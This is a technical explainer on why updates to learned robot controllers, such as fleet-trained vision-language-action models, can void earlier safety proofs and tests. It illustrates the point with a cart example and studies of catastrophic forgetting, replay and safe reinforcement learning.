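# Re-verifying robot controllers that keep changing after deployment

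## Robots that learn after deployment, and what it means to verify one

Re-verification means showing again that a robot's controller is safe, or does its job, after someone has changed it. The controller, also called the policy, is the program that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. On a traditional factory robot, an engineer writes this program by hand, tests it and then mostly leaves it alone. In newer robots, it is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs match examples or earn a high score. An update is any change to a deployed controller's weights or code, however it reaches the robot.

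The largest of these networks are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction ("restock the freezer") and outputs robot actions, typically a short sequence of joint movements at a time. Developers first train it on a large, broad collection of images, text and robot recordings, then adapt it to particular jobs. According to *SOP* (2026), which describes a training system from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, broad training produces a model that can handle many objects and instructions, but the second stage is needed because people expect a household robot to be as reliable as a dedicated appliance.

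A controller's output also affects its later input. If it moves an arm and the arm shifts a cup, the camera records the cup in its new place, and that image goes back into the controller. Engineers call the controller and the physical robot, linked in this way, the closed loop. Errors carry forward through the loop, so a poor grasp early in a tea-making run can cause a spill minutes later.

### Three ways a deployed controller changes

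The most familiar route is the over-the-air release, a new software version that the maker sends to deployed robots over a network, as phone makers do. The maker decides what goes in and when it ships, and each change has a version number and a date. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) describes a November 2026 release for the humanoid robot Bumi. It mostly concerned voice control and dancing, but it also added a physical behaviour, a storage sequence that the robot starts by itself when its battery is below 5%. An earlier release, V3.0, had changed movement performance and safety functions. The controller does not change between releases, so there is at least time to examine each one.

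In fleet learning, developers train one shared controller on the experience of many deployed robots and send the result back to all of them. Engineers set the schedule once, and the training program then sends out new weights on that schedule without anyone having to approve each version. In *SOP*, new weights go out at short intervals and take seconds to tens of seconds to arrive.

Adaptation can also happen on the robot itself, or on a computer beside it. *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a single graphics card both runs and trains the controller for two robots, copying new weights across at a set interval while the robots keep working. Another method, RLT, leaves a VLA's weights fixed and trains a correction on top of them from one robot's experience. When *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used RLT as a comparison, success on a phone-charging task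 rose from 60.0% to 75.8%. In these cases, whoever switches on the learning makes the decision to change the controller, which can then change many times in a working session. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory can end up with different controllers, and the manufacturer may never hold a copy of either robot's new weights.

### One shared controller, retrained while it works

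The main published case of fleet learning comes from AgiBot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single VLA on 16 dual-arm robots doing eight jobs. Four were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer or putting a misplaced item back. The other four, which take three to five minutes each, were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. AgiBot's plain-language account, also titled *Learning while Deploying* (2026), describes deployment as "a training loop through which the policy improves".

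Before the loop started, the team trained the model to imitate 336.6 hours of human demonstrations. It then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial from a score instead of copying examples, using a stored collection of 652.5 hours that also included earlier robot runs and deliberate explorations of failure. Once deployed, each robot uploaded a recording of every complete attempt, or episode. A human operator could take over if an attempt was going wrong, and the correction went into the same pool. A central learner drew its training batches in roughly equal parts from old and new recordings. It used a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an action was given the eventual success or failure, and shifted the controller towards actions with higher estimates. Only the part of the VLA that generates movements, about 300 million weights, changed at this stage,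 while the part that processes images and language stayed frozen.

All 16 robots received new weights after every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour run that the team profiled for speed, the median delivery took 38 seconds and 99% took no more than 55. The published algorithm deploys the latest controller to every robot as soon as the step count reaches a multiple of the chosen period. Wang and colleagues describe no test or safety check before deployment, and they list among their method's limitations that it does not explicitly address execution safety. Operators could take over during an attempt, which was a real safeguard, but they could not know beforehand whether the next set of weights was worse than the last.

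The robots did wait for the end of an episode before loading new weights. *SOP*, whose infrastructure the project builds on, calls such moments "safe boundaries", but the reason it gives for waiting is that a change mid-episode would corrupt the recorded data.

After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of new experience, the shared controller averaged 0.95 across the eight tasks, up from 0.88 before the online stage and 0.76 with imitation alone. The paper's abstract calls this a 95% success rate, which is generous, because the average mixes two measures. Each attempt at a grocery job counts as a success or a failure, but on the long jobs human evaluators gave each step 1 point, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, or nothing. The long jobs averaged 0.91. If each step of a six-step job had a 91% chance of going right, independently of the rest, only about 57% of runs would be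 faultless. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but 0.95 does not mean that the robots make tea correctly 95% of the time. The score used for training is even coarser. It is 1 for an episode that ends in success and 0 for any other, so a successful run that narrowly misses an obstacle scores the same as one that keeps well clear of it.

By October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* had applied the idea to 96 AgiBot robots, raising the success rate on a phone-packing task from 79.2% to 98.3%. The controller runs on cloud servers, which compute the actions and send them to the robots, so a new version can take effect without any download to the robots. Robots on the same task may use different versions at the same time, and each set of actions is labeled with the version that produced it.

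The same work tunes the update schedule for performance. With 16 robots on the phone-packing task, sending out new weights every 100 training steps gave 75.0% success, every 500 steps gave 86.7%, and every 1,500 steps gave 80.0%. With 120 trials per setting, the gap between the 500-step and 1,500-step schedules could be chance. Anyone who wants to check each version has to keep up with a schedule chosen to help learning. More experience also doesn't always improve the controller. When only eight robots contributed, success rates on phone packing and on a stool-assembly task fell below their starting levels.

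All of this took place on fleets that developers ran for training. Learning from robots at work for paying customers is still largely a goal. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, described a chicken-and-egg problem in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, in which robots have to do useful work before that work can yield data, but need data to become useful. Even so, about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, 44% of them AgiBot's, according to a count by the research firm Smart Analytics Global reported in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026).

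Unitree, AgiBot's main Chinese rival, wants to automate the engineering as well as the training. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) reports that its project, Unitree Rehearsal, aims to build robots whose software improves with as little human work as possible, although people will still give feedback and assess performance. AI agents search research papers, write control code, and train and test it in simulation. The best results are then checked for use on real robots, and a separate evaluation system scores the outcome for the next round. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides*, which describes these steps, calls the project closer to a proof of concept than anything else. In Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing,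 concedes that automated self-improvement is moving more slowly in robotics than in large AI models, but says that putting 10,000 robots into testing and evaluation would be "entirely manageable". If the project works, an update could replace the control code as well as the weights.

### What verification, testing and certification deliver

Whether an update is acceptable depends on the controller's specification, a precise statement of what people require the controller to do or not do, and for which inputs or conditions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, must reach the break room at some point, and must never enter the conference room while people are using it. Temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually",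 can express these requirements as a formula that a computer can check.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a controller meets its specification for every input the specification covers. For a neural network the basic claim has this form:

> For every input in set φ, the output of network N satisfies ψ.

Here φ (phi) is a set of inputs and ψ (psi) is a condition on the output. Suppose φ contains every sensor reading in which the nearest obstacle is less than half a metre away, and ψ requires a commanded speed of at most 0.1 metres per second. The proof covers all of the infinitely many readings in φ, including those no tester would think to try. If the claim is false, the attempt to prove it may produce a counterexample, a reading at which the network commands too high a speed.

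The proof covers only φ, which concerns the network's commands, and a low commanded speed does not guarantee that the robot never hits anything. Proving that stronger claim about the closed loop requires a mathematical model of the brakes, the floor and the sensor delay as well as the network, and the conclusion is only as good as the model. For a VLA, even specifying the property is difficult, because the inputs are camera images and nobody has a good way to define the set of all images that show a hand near the gripper.

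Testing means running the controller on a finite number of cases and counting the results. It requires no mathematical description of the network or the world, so it works on a VLA with billions of weights. The result is an estimate. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives an example in which a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 runs has a true success rate between 80.5% and 95.9%, at 95% confidence. With 1,030 runs, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%, but it still applies only to conditions like those of the test. Falsification is a more targeted kind of test that searches for an input on which the controller breaks its specification. Finding such an input proves that the controller can fail, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, not finding one doesn't guarantee that the controller meets its specification.

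Certification is a formal decision by a manufacturer, an assessor or an authority that a product meets the rules. The people who make it look at the evidence, which may include proofs, test records and design documents, and somebody signs. What comes out is permission to sell or use the product and a name to hold responsible, and the decision can be no better than the evidence underneath it. (Control theorists use the related word "certificate" for a mathematical function that proves something about the closed loop. No authority issues those.)

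In robot-learning papers, and in reports about them, "verification" often means only checking whether the robot finished the task. ENPIRE, a 2026 project from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, has AI coding agents rewrite the programs that train robot arms. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes a module in it that "verifies each result". For inserting a pin, this means checking visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force together, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*. The agent writes such checks itself, from a few minutes of example video. They may be good checks, and the project's 99% success rate on fiddly tasks, which allows up to eight attempts at each subtask, depends on them. But each check tests a single outcome afterwards and proves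 nothing about the next attempt.

A proof, test result or certification decision applies only to the controller that was examined, with the weights it had at the time. After an update the fleet runs a different network, and the old evidence may not hold for it, because even a small change in weights can alter behaviour in situations nobody has checked. A maker that ships numbered releases can, in principle, gather new evidence before each one. In AgiBot's four-hour run, however, the controller was updated at least once every 50 training steps. Wang and colleagues published scores for the controller before and after the online stage, but not for any of the versions the robots ran in between.

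## Why an update voids an earlier verification result

One position and one adjustable number are enough to show how an update can undo a proof. As a running example, take a cart on a track, where x is the cart's position, measured from the middle. At every time step the cart moves to

> x_next = 1.1x + u + w

The factor 1.1 makes the cart unstable, so without control it drifts 10% further from the middle at each step. The disturbance w, perhaps a gust or an uneven piece of track, can take any value from −0.3 to 0.3. The specification requires |x| ≤ 1 at all times. The controller has one weight, k, and its command is u = −kx, which pushes the cart back in proportion to its distance from the middle.

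The safety proof starts by substituting the controller, which gives x_next = (1.1 − k)x + w. From any position within the limits, the next position is therefore at most |1.1 − k| + 0.3 from the middle. If |1.1 − k| + 0.3 ≤ 1, the cart stays within the limits at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. The condition holds when k is between 0.4 and 1.8. With a smaller k the controller pushes back too weakly, and with a larger k it overshoots.

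Suppose the maker verified k = 0.5. The cart's next position is then at most 0.9, even from the edge at x = 1. An update lowers k to 0.35, perhaps because training rewarded low effort (under random disturbances, the new commands are typically about 15% smaller). From the edge, the cart can now reach 1.05. Even from the middle, it passes 1 on the seventh step if w stays at 0.3, and then approaches 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. With k = 0.5, the same steady push would never move it past 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

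### Why ordinary tests seldom catch it

Suppose the testers draw w uniformly at random from its range at each step. The cart leaves its limits only after a run of large pushes in the same direction, and with k = 0.35 it is outside them in only about one step in ten million. A campaign of 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of showing a violation, but it would show an improved effort score. Real disturbances often persist, though. A sloping floor pushes the cart the same way at every step, and seven such steps can be enough to take it outside the limits.

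Real robots usually fail more often than this, but still so rarely that a change in the failure rate is hard to detect. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 runs, or roughly one in 2,800, for the four-legged robot Go2. At that rate, there is a 98% chance of seeing no failures in fifty runs. If an update doubled the rate, 2,800 runs would produce two failures on average instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

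A 2025 recall of Waymo's robotaxis covers software that could prioritise getting out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall applies to software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 12 citations linked to the behaviour, the first on 25 September. Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November. But the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation covering further school-bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. It had not determined a probable cause, so those incidents don't prove that the fix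 failed, but a fix is also an update and needs the same checks as any other.

### Three reasons the old evidence does not transfer

**A proof is about particular weights.** The running example shows this, because the number 0.5 appears in the inequality. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) studied the same problem in self-driving cars, where engineers keep fine-tuning a network after verifying it. They formalized the problem as follows: given that the old network meets its specification, decide whether the new one does too, possibly over a larger set of inputs.

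A neural network's weights affect almost every part of the proof. A common approach turns the network into a system of equations in which the weights are the coefficients. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). The verifier has to consider different combinations of neurons being on or off, and it uses numerical bounds to rule out many combinations at once. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, point out that even small changes in weights can switch neurons on or off, so old bounds may no longer hold. But if engineers only narrow the set of inputs and leave the network unchanged, every old bound stays valid.

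Repairs made for safety have the same difficulty. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), researchers used the failures found by a verifier to repair a controller, then verified it again, and repeated the cycle until a proof succeeded. One repair method attached a small patch to the network, which changed less of the controller's behaviour than other repairs did. However, the verifier could not handle the patched network's structure, so the researchers had no closed-loop certificate for it.

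Statistical evidence is just as specific. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained controllers for a quadrotor and for a cart balancing a pole, and tested them on randomly drawn simulated scenarios. Their certificate bounds the probability of a violation below a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence. It applies only to one set of weights, one distribution of starting states and disturbances, and a fixed number of steps.

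**Small differences can compound in the closed loop.** Showing that the updated controller's commands are close to the old ones may therefore not be enough to avoid new proofs. In the running example, the commands for k = 0.5 and k = 0.35 never differ by more than 0.15 at any position within the limits. But under a steady push of 0.3, the two carts settle 0.45 apart, because the difference made at each step adds to what remains of the earlier ones. If k fell below 0.1, the cart's distance from the middle would keep growing under such a push.

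Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied controllers that learn by copying recordings of an expert. They proved that, even in some systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, any smooth, deterministic imitator can make larger errors in operation than on the recorded data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In one of their simulations, sending no commands at all eventually did better than every learned controller. If the physical system may be unstable, as the cart is, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in these errors.

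The same argument applies to a network retrained to match its predecessor on stored data. These are worst cases, in which the learner doesn't know the physics. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that sufficiently varied recordings prevent the problem, and that committing to several actions at a time, as many VLAs do, can reduce it. So an update that closely matches the old controller on recorded data may well be fine, but the match doesn't prove that it is.

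**A new controller visits different states.** Under the old controller, with k = 0.5, a cart that starts in the middle never goes past 0.75, whatever the disturbances. Logs from such runs therefore contain no positions between 0.75 and 1, however many runs there are. Under the new controller, the cart has to pass through that region before it fails.

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, makes the point general. In words:

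> new score − old score = 1/(1 − γ) × the average advantage of the new controller's actions, over the states the new controller visits

The scores are expected totals over a run. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less, so γ = 0.999 gives weight to roughly the next 1,000 steps. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the old controller's average choice, assuming the old controller takes over again afterwards. To calculate the change in score, a tester needs the average advantage over the states the new controller visits, but the old tests sampled the states the old controller visited. *Muesli* (2021), which uses the lemma to design a training method, notes that performance can fall if an update makes the robot spend more time in a state where it had no training. Updates can also remove old skills directly, through forgetting.

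*Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) bounds how far the visited states can shift. If β measures how much the action probabilities change on average, over the states the old controller visited, then the old and new controllers' state distributions differ by at most 2β/(1 − γ), on a scale where 2 means no overlap. With γ = 0.999, the bound reaches 2 when β is only 0.001. It therefore doesn't rule out that two controllers that choose differently once in a thousand steps will visit entirely different states. Most updates will shift the states much less, but a tester can't use the bound to identify them.

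### Why reweighting old trials does not help

Engineers can try to evaluate the new controller with old robot trials, using a method called importance sampling. It gives more weight to runs whose actions the new controller would have been likelier to choose than the old one, much as pollsters give more weight to young respondents when their sample has too few. For each step of a recorded run, engineers divide the new controller's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old controller's. They multiply these ratios together, then multiply the run's score by the result. On average the method gives the right answer, provided the old controller had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

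The multiplier for a run is the product of the multipliers at each step, so small changes compound. Even if no action becomes more than 1% likelier at any step, the multiplier for a run of 1,000 steps can reach 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. That run would count as much as 21,000 ordinary ones. At 20 actions a second, 1,000 steps take only 50 seconds. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the general rule, which researchers call the curse of horizon. If the multiplier at each step can be as large as C, the number of trials needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to C^H, where H is the number of steps.

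The figure of 21,000 is a maximum, which a run reaches only if the changes at every step go in the same direction. When 1% changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the old trials may still be useful. But if the changes are 10%, and each step's multiplier is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, the average squared multiplier per step is 1.01. Over 1,000 independent steps, the average squared multiplier for the whole run is also about 21,000, so an estimate needs roughly 21,000 times as many trials.

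The calculation may fail without any obvious sign. In an example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance of the multiplier rises from 2.8 for runs of 4 steps to 5.8 billion for runs of 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated runs was lower for 64 steps than for 32, which is impossible for the true variance. Most of the variance comes from runs so rare that the simulation never produced them. An engineer who saw these results could believe that a worthless estimate was precise.

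For the cart, the method fails even sooner. Both controllers are deterministic and give the same command only when x is exactly 0, so almost every recorded run gets a multiplier of zero. Other methods can avoid the exponential growth by reweighting individual states instead of whole runs. These methods still need old data that cover the new controller's states and actions, as Jiang and Xie explain, and the cart's logs have nothing beyond 0.75.

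### Results can lapse without any change in weights

A verification result can also become invalid when the controller stays the same but the system it controls changes. Suppose a heavier load raises the factor 1.1 in the running example to 1.25. The safe range for k becomes 0.55 to 1.95, which excludes the verified value k = 0.5. The cart then behaves exactly as it did after the bad update, with a worst-case drift of 1.2.

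Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *SplitAdapter* on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, which had to pick up a box, carry it and put it down. With the same fixed controller, the robot completed all nine trials with a 2 kg box, five of nine at 4 kg and two of nine at 6 kg. The 6 kg box was outside the range used in training, so the poor results there are not very surprising, but a customer could have the robot carry a box that heavy without changing the software.

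Camera position matters at least as much for VLAs. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) moved the camera 15 degrees around the base of a real robot arm doing five household tasks. Average success fell from 64.7% to 14.7% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and from 63.3% to 16.0% for π0, another widely used VLA. A 5-degree shift lowered each model's success rate by at least ten percentage points. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that moving a wrist camera by 3 cm, which a technician could do while replacing a part, can halve the success rate.

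Surrounding software can have the same effect by adding delay. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a 100-millisecond delay in computing actions cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task with a slowly moving target, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another task. Testing a slower computer on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on others. Delay can also break a proof, as the cart example shows. If the controller with k = 0.5 acts on the position from one step earlier, two full pushes one way followed by four the other way take the cart from rest in the middle to 1.01.

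### What a guarantee can cover

How much work an update creates depends on what the original guarantee covered. Most of the evidence described so far, such as the statement "k = 0.5 is safe" or a test score for a particular version of a VLA, applies to one controller. After an update, someone has to produce the evidence again for the new controller, though they may be able to reuse part of the earlier work. They can also compare the two versions directly. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) includes differential verification in its overview of such methods, which proves limits on how far the outputs of two fixed networks can differ. The overview lists no guarantee for individual outputs when a network adapts during use.

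A guarantee can instead cover every controller in a defined set, such as those with k between 0.4 and 1.8. An update to k = 0.6 then needs only a check that 0.6 lies in the range, not a new proof. The same check rejects k = 0.35 before it reaches a robot. Engineers must first find the set and prove it safe, which takes a line of algebra when the controller has one weight. AgiBot's learner adjusted about 300 million weights, and a safe set in that many dimensions is far harder to describe, and harder still to prove safe.

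The broadest guarantee covers the whole system, whatever the learned controller does. It usually relies on a fixed guard that overrides any command that could take the robot out of its safe region. An update to the controller then needs no new safety proof, as long as the guard and everything it depends on stay the same. The maker still has to test whether the robot does its job, because a cart that the guard keeps pushing back to the middle may be safe but unable to complete its task.

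The safe range for k and any guard on the cart depend on the factor 1.1 and the disturbance limit of 0.3, so a heavier load would require new proofs for the range and the guard.

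## How training on new tasks erases safe behaviour

An update meant to teach a robot a new task can erase something it used to do well. A warehouse robot trained on a new kind of shelf might become clumsy with the old kind, or stop slowing down near people. Researchers call a severe loss of this sort catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s.

### Why new data overwrite old behaviour

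Training proceeds in small steps. In each one, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then computes the gradient, which gives how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The gradient reflects performance only on the examples in the batch. If none of them involves a hand near the gripper, the calculation does nothing to prevent a change that makes the robot worse around hands.

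Training on a new task can erase safe behaviour because most weights in a neural network contribute to many behaviours. A change that improves the robot's grip on a new cup also slightly changes what it does near a person's hand, and training consists of thousands of such changes.

Safe behaviour is especially easy to erase because the situations that call for it are rare. If a hand comes near the gripper in one episode out of 10,000, then 1,000 new episodes have about a 90% chance of containing no example. A good controller makes examples even rarer, because a robot that slows down early has few near-collisions and so records little about how to get out of one.

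In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on four parking layouts in turn: perpendicular spaces, diagonal spaces at 25 and then 50 degrees, and parallel spaces. Each layout got 500,000 training steps. One of the three algorithms tested was PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that learns only from the controller's most recent attempts. PPO's success at perpendicular parking collapsed soon after training moved on to the 25-degree spaces, although the two manoeuvres are much alike. By the end, its success rate on earlier layouts was on average 90 percentage points lower than just after it had learned them.

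The researchers then mixed the four layouts at random, with the same total amount of training. Each algorithm did about as well on every layout as when it trained on that layout alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four skills, and the earlier loss of skill came from the order of the data. The published scores count only successful parking, so they don't show how many failures were crashes and how many were timeouts.

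### A penalty for changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, tries to protect old skills without keeping the old data. It adds a penalty to the loss:

> total loss = loss on the new task + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i (theta) is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of training on the old task. The penalty grows with the square of the difference, as if a spring pulled each weight back towards its old value. F_i is the stiffness of that spring, an estimate of how much the old task depended on the weight. λ (lambda) sets the strength of all the springs together, and Σ_i adds up the penalties for all the weights.

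To estimate F_i, engineers run the old controller on the old task and record what it senses and does. For each recorded action, they calculate how quickly the logarithm of its probability changes as weight i changes, then square that rate. F_i, known as the Fisher information, is the average of these squares. A high value means a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the robot's behaviour in the recorded situations.

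The cart from the running example shows why this protection is limited. Its old weight is k = 0.5, and it is safe for k between 0.4 and 1.8. Suppose the new training rewards low effort, so that the loss falls by g for each unit by which k falls. With the penalty added, the loss is lowest at

> k = 0.5 − g/(λF)

The updated cart is safe only if g is at most 0.1λF. The penalty is soft, meaning that for any fixed λ, a large enough reward for saving effort moves k out of the safe range. The formula doesn't include the limit at 0.4, so moving k from 0.41 to 0.39 adds only slightly more penalty than moving it from 0.43 to 0.41. Engineers can raise λ, but this also holds back the changes that the new task needs.

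F itself can be misleading. If the cart's controller adds a little random noise to its commands, as controllers in reinforcement learning usually do, F is the average of x² divided by the variance of the noise. With k = 0.5 and random disturbances, the cart stays near the middle, and the average of x² is about 0.047. If the recorded positions covered the whole permitted track evenly, the average would be 0.33 and F would be seven times as large. The old controller kept the cart away from the edges, so F calculated from the logs understates how important the controller's weight is there.

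In the parking experiment, EWC helped only a little. Nolle and colleagues tried five settings with PPO, and the best reduced the average loss on earlier layouts from 90 percentage points to 76. Raising λ from 1 to 10 did not reduce forgetting further, but it halved the small head start that earlier training gave on the next layout.

### Reward against safety in three simulated robots

Most forgetting studies measure only how well a robot does its tasks. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) also measured safety violations on three simulated robots. Two of them, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, earn reward for running forward but must stay under a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second for the HalfCheetah and 2.6 for the Ant. Every million steps, the simulation either removes legs (one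 from the HalfCheetah, two from the Ant) or restores the missing ones. The third robot is an arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with a coffee mug in the way. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds.

The safety measure is the total cost during training divided by the number of times the robot faced each task. For the runners, each time step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. For the arm, the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on its side. Forgetting is the drop in reward, or in success rate for the arm, between the end of one period on a task and the start of the next, as a share of what the robot had gained by training. A score of 0.588 means that the robot had lost about 59% of its gains by the time the task came back. The forgetting score does not include safety for either the runners or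 the arm.

The safety constraints were soft too. The safe-learning methods aimed to keep the cost low on average, and the arm's episode continued even after the mug fell over. The results for the HalfCheetah, averaged over tasks and seeds, were:

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 1,536 | 0.588 | 495 |
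| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

EWC alone left forgetting unchanged. It also hardly reduced the cost, because it preserves whatever the old controller did, and a controller trained only for reward had learned to break the speed limit. CPO, which restricts each update to changes that should keep the expected cost within bounds, was far safer but forgot more than twice as much as PPO. Safety and retention do not always conflict so sharply, though. CPPO-PID, which adjusts the weight on safety automatically during training, had a low cost and forgot no more than PPO.

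Safe EWC combines the EWC penalty with a change to the reward, subtracting five times the cost at every step. When the HalfCheetah moves just above the speed limit, it gains about 3.2 per step for forward speed and loses 5. Ignoring effort, it would have to exceed about 8.2 metres per second to get more reward than it gets just under the limit. Safe EWC had the lowest average cost in the table, but the standard deviation was 452, larger than the average, so its advantage over CPO may be due to chance.

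Coursey and colleagues also tried a version that left the reward unchanged and used EWC to protect mainly the weights linked to low-cost behaviour, so that unsafe habits would fade. Its cost on the HalfCheetah was 6,294, close to that of ordinary EWC.

The same safety penalty worked much less well with the coffee mug. Safe EWC cut the cost from PPO's 112,000 to about 25,000, but it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 89% for PPO. A fallen mug adds 90 to the cost at each step, or 450 after multiplying by five, so an arm can do fairly well by keeping away from the mug and leaving the drawer open. CPO succeeded 85% of the time at a cost of about 69,000.

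CPO's cost also jumped when training switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The first jump could reflect inexperience with a new movement, but the cost jumped again when the arm returned to the button task, which it had already trained on. The researchers interpret this as forgetting of the safety constraint. This is close to a direct observation of later training erasing safe behaviour, though only with one algorithm in one simulation.

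### Replaying old data

In experience replay, engineers keep some of the old data in a replay buffer and mix it into the new training batches. The gradient then reflects both old and new tasks, so a change that damages an old skill raises the loss. This protects the skill only while its data remain in the buffer. In Nolle and colleagues' experiment, the SAC algorithm trained from a buffer holding its latest million steps. It kept its skill at perpendicular parking well into training on the third layout, then lost it as new recordings replaced the old ones.

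Replay works very well on large pretrained robot models. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two VLAs, Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on a series of simulated household tasks. Each model has about three billion weights. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard test set for robot arms that is divided into groups of ten tasks. In one group, LIBERO-Object, the robot picks up groceries such as soup, butter or milk and puts them in a basket.

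The study measures how far success on each task falls, on average, after the model learns later ones. On LIBERO-Object, Pi0's success rate fell by 69.6 percentage points with plain sequential training and 60.8 points with EWC, but rose by 0.7 points with replay. GR00T's fell by 75.2 points with sequential training, 76.6 with EWC and 0.4 with replay.

GR00T's losses without replay occurred even though only the part that generates movements was being trained. The image and language parts stayed frozen, as they did in AgiBot's fleet, so freezing them doesn't prevent forgetting. AgiBot's learner did have a form of replay built in, because it drew about half of each batch from older recordings, the same balance that Liu and colleagues used.

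The near-zero losses required old data amounting to between 15% and 20% of the recordings for each task. With 2%, Pi0 lost between 0.04 and 0.23, depending on the group of tasks, and GR00T between 0.12 and 0.53. Liu and colleagues give a more favourable account in their introduction, where they write that forgetting is often zero with as little as 2%. Smaller networks trained from scratch mostly did worse with 2%, losing between 0.31 and 0.71. With 0.2%, every model forgot most of what it had learned.

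Skills that seemed lost were often easy to recover. The researchers took the image and language part of a Pi0 model that had since been trained on another task and retrained the model on the earlier one. It regained its best performance in about 6% to 10% of the original training steps, while a small network needed between 33% and 187%. The test used the complete recordings for the old task, so the result is useful to a maker that knows which skill is missing and still has the data. A robot that has stopped avoiding hands remains dangerous until somebody notices, and a runtime guard that corrects its commands can make the loss harder to notice.

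Real robots show a similar pattern. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found severe forgetting when they trained a VLA on one real task after another, and robust results once they added replay. A later study by many of the same researchers, *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that replay can fail because of how software outside the network converts its outputs into physical movements. A VLA typically outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, which the software scales using the range of movements in the training data. If engineers recalculate that range after each new task, the same output may move a joint twice as far as before.

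The tests used one-armed and two-armed set-ups, in sequences of five tasks such as stacking bowls, folding a towel and packing a bag. With replay, scores on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.1 points out of 100 when the scale was fixed, but fell by 22.7 points when it was recalculated at each stage. A check that compares only the weights of the old and new controllers would miss the change of scale.

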